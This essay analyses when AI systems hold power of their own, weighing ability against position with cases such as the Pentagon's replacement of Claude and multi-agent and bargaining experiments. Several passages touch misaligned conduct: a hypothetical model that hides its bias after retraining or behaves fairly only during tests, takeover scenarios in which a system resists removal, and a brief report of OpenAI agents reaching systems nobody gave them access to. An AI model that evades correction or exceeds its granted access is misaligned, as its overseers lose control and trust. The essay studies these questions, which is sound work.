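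An AI agent can similarly gain power of its own to the extent that its dispositions, rather than its principal's orders, determine outcomes that the principal cannot easily observe or undo. Difficulty with either step is enough, because the principal must both notice an outcome and reverse it in order to correct it.

An agent's ability to affect its environment is separate from whether the power it exercises is its own. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) calls this ability "efficacy" and contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. An agent that executes every trade exactly as its client ordered has high efficacy, but the power is the client's. An adviser that can only recommend trades may have more power of its own if the client approves every recommendation without looking.

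The test should count an agent's dispositions only if they guide its choices across changing circumstances. Without this condition, a shop's scale that reads 2% too heavy would pass, because nobody ordered the error and the shopkeeper may not notice it for years. But the scale, like the payments program, works in a fixed way and cannot adjust what it does to reach a result. If the shopkeeper starts checking weights by hand, the scale will not start overcharging people in some other way. Lukes would still want more, since he ties power to responsibility.

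### Lettuce and apples

Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI agent choose its growers and sign contracts with them. The chain tells the agent to accept the cheapest bids from dependable growers.

Lettuce contracts last a week. Delivery records show which growers are dependable, managers see all the bids the next morning, and a grower who loses one week can win the next. The chain holds the power over lettuce growers. The agent decides thousands of these contracts but has almost no power of its own, because it applies the chain's order and the managers can quickly correct it.

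Apple contracts last ten years, because new trees take years to bear fruit and growers won't plant them without a buyer. The agent has to judge how dependable a grower will be over the next decade, because no record shows this. It happens to be wary of small farms. The growers it rejects pull up their orchards, and the chain never learns how well they would have done. So when the same agent handles apple contracts, on the same day and with the same permissions, it has considerable power of its own.

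The chain could look for this difference by rerunning old bids through the agent, once with its current instructions and once with an added instruction to favour small farms among the dependable ones. It could then repeat both runs with a rival model that is equally good at its other work. The table gives invented results for the share of contracts going to small farms.

| Model and order | Lettuce | Apples |
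|---|---|---|
| Present model, present order | 20% | 15% |
| Present model, order favouring small farms | 70% | 20% |
| Rival model, present order | 22% | 55% |
| Rival model, order favouring small farms | 72% | 60% |

For lettuce, changing the principal's order moves the share by 50 percentage points, and changing the model moves it by 2. For apples, changing the order moves it by 5 points, and changing the model moves it by 40. These figures apply Dahl's subtraction separately to the principal's orders and to the agent's dispositions.

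The chain could not learn from these figures which model judges apple growers better. To find out, it could give a few contracts at random to growers the agent had rejected, but it would have to wait years for the answer. That delay is one reason the agent's apple decisions are hard to observe.

The chain could also regain some of the power by discovering the agent's disposition. If the managers see the figures and keep the current model because they prefer large farms, the model's wariness becomes their policy. They still cannot undo the contracts the agent has already signed.

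### Who can change the disposition?

The model's developer may also have power over the growers. If it deliberately trained the model to avoid small farms, perhaps because it had invested in large ones, it is using the chain's agent for its own ends. Training records and instructions to staff would be evidence of this, and the model might also avoid small farms when other supermarkets used it.

If the wariness was an accident of training, the developer could still remove it once somebody noticed. Lange might say this leaves the power with the developer, because constitutive control does not require control over every output. But a central bank still decides this month's interest rate even though parliament can rewrite its mandate. In the same way, a model can have power over growers while the developer has power over the model. The model has less of this power if the developer watches it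 closely and can correct it quickly.

Retraining would provide further evidence. If the developer trains the model to treat small farms fairly and it does so from then on, the developer had the power to change its disposition. If the model instead stops citing farm size but begins to reject the same growers for their poor roads or old tractors, or treats them fairly only during tests, its disposition would have persisted against outside pressure, as a friend's character does in Lange's account. Rejecting the same growers on new grounds would not be conclusive, because small farms may really have older tractors. The developer would need to give the model bids that differ only in farm size.

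Even if the agent has power of its own, that would not excuse the supermarket chain. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite she could not have prevented once the dog was loose. The supermarket's managers knew they could not check ten-year forecasts or reverse ten-year contracts, and they could have kept the apple decisions for themselves.

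## What happens when ability or position changes and the other does not

The supermarket chain could measure the effects of its orders and of its model separately by changing one at a time. Researchers can do the same with ability and position, changing one while holding the other fixed to see how much the system's influence changes.

If a model loses all its users, Morriss would say it keeps its power because it can still do everything it could do before, while Emerson would say it has lost its power because nobody depends on it. If a company puts a more capable model in the same role, Morriss would expect the new model to have more power than the old one. Emerson would expect this only if people now want the model's help more or find it harder to replace.

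Observing AI systems in ordinary use cannot show whether their influence comes from ability or access, because companies tend to give their most capable models the most access. Better evidence comes from withdrawals, in which a model loses its access but keeps its ability, and from experiments that vary only one of the two.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, saying there was no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train it. ChatGPT could still debug code as well as before, but it had lost its place in Italian offices.

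*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. The two groups' output was very similar on the business days before the ban. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after it, then recovered.

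Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reports less dramatic effects. According to the summary in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), data from 36,000 GitHub users showed that experienced developers were as productive overall without ChatGPT, though slightly slower on simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers wrote more and better code without it, so some of them may have been relying on a tool that made them less productive.

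Kreitmeir and Raschky note that programmers had several ways to get round the ban immediately, and that it did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. The ban was therefore a test of dependence on one product, not on language models as a class.

A tool can be very useful without making people depend on it. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites an experiment in which developers with Copilot finished a programming task about 56% faster than those without it. If Copilot saves a programmer that much time, losing ChatGPT matters less. Dependence has probably grown since the ban. The review also reports an estimate that, by the end of 2024, US developers had AI help with about 30% of the functions they contributed.

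Some Italian developers complained online that ChatGPT had become an essential part of their day, but it is hard to find any power it had over them. It had refused them nothing and had no goal that required anything from them, and most could soon work without it or reach it another way. The regulator, however, showed that it had power over OpenAI.

### The model that users wanted back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

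OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because a group of monthly subscribers were attached to it. The model's ability cannot explain the decision, since it was no more capable after its return than before and OpenAI was already offering a stronger model.

This protection lasted about six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold, but that OpenAI was determined to go ahead. The company did not change the API at that time, which other firms' software uses to access its models, so GPT-4o was losing only part of its position.

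The power here belonged mainly to the customers, who could cancel their subscriptions. GPT-4o had no way to threaten OpenAI. Similarly, a popular teacher may keep a job for another year because parents protest, even if the teacher never asks them to.

But the teacher's charm is still part of the explanation, and so was the model's. GPT-4o's dispositions had made users attached to it in a way OpenAI could not undo overnight, which gives the model a little power of its own under the delegation test. OpenAI then tried to make that attachment transferable. It says the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A company that can copy what people love about a model can move them to its successor, so attachment only weakly protects any particular model.

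### Seven months to replace Claude

A dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic gives a better idea of how long a large organisation needs to replace a model. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Until early 2026, its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that helps the military sort and analyse intelligence.

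Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a court ruling on Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department and the events behind it. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

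Replacing Claude was expected to take a while. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had already quoted an official who said there would have to be an "orderly replacement". A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that exchanging one model for another was simple. The slow part was disconnecting Claude from each piece of software separately and getting security approval for any replacement.

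Users also had to unlearn the habits they had formed with Claude. They had learned from experience which of its answers to double-check, and Scientific American expected them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that staff might be slightly more likely to trust the new system too much at first.

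The 180 days ended on 2 September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying that about 90% of the work had moved and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. In early October, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC story, reported that the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because Claude had been in several systems. The whole process took about seven months.

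It is less clear what the Pentagon lost by switching. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said there had been no operational impact. But Sankar also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he had a reason to describe switching as painless. Michael said that some Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but neither he nor Sankar offered a measurement.

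The department could not have stopped using Claude immediately. McNamee cites a Washington Post report that the military would keep using it in its campaign in Iran until a replacement was ready.

Anthropic had something the department needed and was willing to withhold it unless its terms were met, so it met the condition for power based on dependence. It still didn't get its terms. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and the department later turned to Google and xAI as well. A supplier in Anthropic's position can harm a customer until it is replaced, but a customer that can bear a few awkward months does not have to give in. The government also had powers of its own, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September a court let the exclusion stand.

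Claude itself had little part in this dispute. The official who spoke to Axios complained that the model might unexpectedly block certain uses, which would have been a refusal by the system. But the two sides were arguing about a contract, and it was the company that refused. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, which is the lesson Emerson would have drawn.

In all three cases, somebody was able to withdraw the system. Organisations are least likely to withdraw the systems they depend on most, so cases like these probably understate how much power a position can give.

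### Moving the same model around a group

Experiments with groups of AI agents avoid this problem, because researchers can put an agent in any position. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) built groups of five agents that ran on the same model and had the same information. The agents predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a patient would return to hospital. They answered over several rounds and could see the earlier answers of the agents they were connected to.

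The researchers ran each group twice, once unaltered and once with one agent's answer replaced by a biased answer they had written. In a star network, where one central agent is connected to all the others, the planted answer had larger effects when it came from the centre than from the edge. Groups that passed answers along a chain or round a circle changed their decisions most, and groups in which every agent could see all the others changed less.

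One of their measures is equivalent to Dahl's subtraction. They count how often an agent's decision moves towards the planted answer and subtract how often it moves away. If 20% of an agent's decisions move towards the planted answer and 5% move away, the proportion that match it rises by 15 percentage points, which is Dahl's p₁ − p₂. Counting all changed decisions would give 25%. The difference matters because some models became less consistent without adopting the bias, and others moved away from it, which Dahl would have called negative power.

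The planted answer was fixed text with no ability, yet it affected other agents' decisions more from the centre than from the edge. This is good evidence that position can contribute to influence without ability. In this case the power clearly belonged to the researchers, because they wrote the text and chose where to put it.

The effect on the group's final answer was often smaller than the effect on its members. If one agent in five changes its answer, a majority vote may come out the same. Moving the planted answer also changed how many agents could see it and how soon. The comparison still holds, because being central largely means reaching more agents sooner, but this does mean that the centre had no special authority beyond its reach.

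A central position can also make a model better at its task. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes star-shaped networks in which six outer agents sent their judgments to a hub. A GPT-4o hub was right 69% of the time and the outer agents 65% in one version, and 75% and 71% in another. Groups running on two other models showed similar gaps of two to five points. The hub could compare six other opinions before it answered, so a tester who looked only at results might mistake its better position for greater ability.

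In the same experiment, between 62% and 77% of the outer agents agreed with the hub. Information flowed only towards the hub, so the hub may have been following the outer agents. The agreement rate is therefore not a reliable measure of the hub's influence.

The effect of a central position depends partly on the dispositions of whoever occupies it. *MAEBE* (2025) compared groups of models that took turns discussing moral questions with star-shaped groups, in which a supervisor was instructed to bring the others to a single answer. Peer pressure was a more common reason for changing an answer in the turn-taking groups than in the stars, especially when the turn-taking groups mixed different models. The supervisor tended to balance the others' opinions, and a supervisor that does this will have less influence than its position allows.

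A persuader's influence also depends on the rest of the network. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), the persuader always held the most-followed position in a simulated social network of 18 to 42 agents and ran on the same model as its audience. The table shows how many agents moved towards the persuader by at least a tenth of the opinion scale, as ranges across the four models tested.

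| | Four sparser networks | Densest network |
|---|---|---|
| One persuader | 69–83% | 22–52% |
| A rival persuader on the other side | 37–55% | 49–68% |

The same model in the same most-followed position could therefore win over most of its audience or less than a third of it. Agents in a dense network hear a lot from one another, which may weaken a lone persuader's influence. But the study had only one dense network, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. When a rival was present, opinions also ended up closer to what the model would have said outside a network, so competition limited the advantage of a good position.

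Most of these groups contained no people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) put agents among humans and found that their effect on the group's consensus did not rise steadily with the proportion of agents. It leaves network design to future research, so it does not show how much an agent would gain by moving from the edge of a human group to its centre.

### Stronger and weaker models in the same role

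Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees for one week in December 2025. The agents made deals without consulting anyone. The company ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

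Comparing Opus and Haiku agents is close to an ideal test of ability with position held fixed. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues,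 and a market of strangers might be harsher.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 bargains between AI agents. A buyer and a seller negotiated the order quantity and price, but only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. In one part of the study, they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini and swapped their roles. The table gives the buyer's average share of the profit.

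| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model got more in either role. As a buyer, it got 10.4 points more than GPT-5-mini did when the seller was weak, but only 2.7 points more when the seller was strong, so the size of its advantage depended on its opponent. The buyer's share differed by about 17 points between the two pairings of a strong model with a weak one.

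Liang and Xu also varied how much each side lost by waiting. A deal worth 100 today might be worth 90 to a patient agent in the next round, but only 40 to an impatient one. In pairings of GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the profit when they were the patient side and about 26% when the sellers were. This gap of about 40 points is more than twice the effect of swapping the models.

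Being able to wait is usually part of a party's position. A tenant with a year left on the lease can refuse a bad offer that a tenant who must leave on Friday would accept. So the result seems to favour position, with three caveats. The researchers chose a very large difference in patience, and a smaller one would have had a smaller effect. They also gave every agent nothing if it failed to reach a deal, so they left out differences in alternatives, the part of position that matters most to Emerson. And patience was only a number in the agents' instructions, which a company could set however it liked.

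In the main experiment, patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the profit, and capability for only 8%. The figure for capability is easy to misread because each model bargained with a copy of itself, so a more capable model faced an equally capable opponent and could not gain much. All the factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation.

A general ranking of models does not predict which one will do better in a negotiation. Alibaba's leading model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to leading models from other companies. In an older result, from *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-4o did nearly 20 points better than the weaker GPT-3.5 as a seller, but GPT-3.5 did better as a buyer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that the choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. Bargaining ability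 seems to consist of several skills and habits, and a role may require only some of them.

Agents can also fail to use a position they have. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), researchers told the same models in plain language that the seller was in either a strong or a weak position. Seven of the eight median prices reported were identical in the two cases, and the eighth was higher when the seller was weak. Liang and Xu's newer models were given patience as a number and did respond to it, but less than the theory predicted. Impatient buyers got 40% of the profit when the theory predicted 13%, and patient buyers got 71% when it predicted 91%.

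### Adding, multiplying, or ability first

These results are relevant to how ability and position combine. One possibility is that they add, so that a given increase in one helps by the same amount whatever the level of the other. Another is that they multiply, so that ability helps more in a good position and neither helps without the other. A third is that position matters but depends on ability over time, because a capable system will eventually gain a good position and a less capable one will lose it.

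The choice can reverse a ranking. With invented scores from 0 to 10, the system in the locked room gets 9 for ability and 2 for position, since one operator reads its answers. The payments program gets 3 for ability and 7 for position. For the ability-first reading, each system's total is its ability multiplied by its position a year later, assuming that position moves halfway towards ability in that year.

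| Reading | Locked-room system | Payments program | More powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 9 + 2 = 11 | 3 + 7 = 10 | Locked-room system |
| Multiply | 9 × 2 = 18 | 3 × 7 = 21 | Payments program |
| Ability first, after a year | 9 × 5.5 = 49.5 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Locked-room system |

Adding the scores works only if they share a common unit. If we scored position from 0 to 20 instead, the totals would be 13 and 17, and the payments program would have the higher total although nothing about it had changed. Multiplying avoids this, since doubling the scale for position doubles both products, but it makes the result depend on what counts as zero.

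Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) criticise multiplying the factors that make an AI system dangerous, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Yet a system without access to tools can still affect the world if people act on what it tells them. Their paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, suggests a formula in which each factor counts separately and pairs of factors can add to the score. In the example, one could add the two scores and some fraction of their product. The locked-room system then scores higher if that fraction is less than a third, and the payments program does if it is more. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any such weights.

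The experiments with planted answers support their criticism. A fixed piece of text has zero ability, so if power were strictly ability multiplied by position, the text should have had no influence from anywhere in the network, but it did have some. This influence does not seem to be power, because the text could not pursue anything. If it is not power, then some minimum of ability is needed to have power at all, and the question of how ability and position combine arises only above that minimum.

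Above that threshold, ability and position seem to multiply each other's effects in bargaining more than they add to them. A buyer's profit is the total profit from the deal multiplied by the buyer's share. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the weakest group of models achieved 91.0% of the largest possible total profit and the strongest group 98.9%, while patience mostly determined the shares. Estimating roughly from these averages, better models raise an impatient buyer's profit against a patient seller from about 37% to 40% of the largest possible total, and a patient buyer's profit against an impatient seller from about 65% to 70%. The same improvement in ability therefore adds nearly twice as much profit when the buyer is in the better position.

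Some models did not respond to being told they were strong, which also fits this reading, since a position does little for an agent that ignores it. One US official's experience fits too, because an able model achieves less when its surroundings limit what it can do. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, and blamed restrictions on those systems, where it was impossible to build agents or connect the assistant to an inbox.

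Together, the studies favour the looser form of multiplication, in which ability and position can each matter alone but matter more in combination. The support is indirect because none of the studies ran the decisive experiment, which would put a strong model and a weak one in turn at the centre and at the edge of the same group and compare all four results.

There is less evidence for the ability-first reading. Most ChatGPT users moved from GPT-4o to stronger models, but OpenAI decided which models to offer them. Claude lost its place at the Pentagon over a contract, not because it had become less capable, which counts against a simple version of the reading. But every replacement the department named came from a company with advanced models of its own. Ability may determine which AI systems can be considered for a position, but not which ones get it.

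The strongest evidence that ability can produce position comes from outside these studies. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face used their skills to reach systems that nobody had given them access to, though the episode was brief.

### Abilities that nobody has tested

Takeover arguments concern systems that outperform the best humans at strategy, persuasion, hacking and research. The strongest models in the bargaining experiments date from late 2025, and they negotiated over used bicycles and simulated wholesale orders. The gap between Opus and Haiku came to a few dollars per item. It would be rash to extrapolate from these results to a system that could outwit every person involved in the deal.

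A far more capable agent might also improve its position, for example by finding a new customer, discovering what the other side was hiding, or persuading the organisers to change the rules. The bargaining experiments let agents only make an offer, accept one or keep talking, which excluded such moves by design so that position stayed fixed. They can show how much ability helps within a given position, but not whether enough ability lets a system leave a bad one.

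The withdrawals have the same gap. ChatGPT did nothing to stay in Italy, GPT-4o did not organise its admirers, and Claude did not resist its removal from military networks. Their positions ended when people decided to end them. In a takeover argument, the system would try to prevent this and might succeed, so three cases in which no system tried are not evidence of how such an attempt would go.

Researchers could test the ability-first reading more directly by letting position change. They could give a strong model and a weak one the same minor role in a simulated company, with the same few permissions. After a month, they would record how much each model controlled and how many colleagues relied on it. If the strong model regularly rose and the weak one did not, ability would be producing position. The simulation would have to be sealed off from real systems and realistic enough that the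 models did not recognise it as a test, and both conditions get harder to meet as models become more capable.
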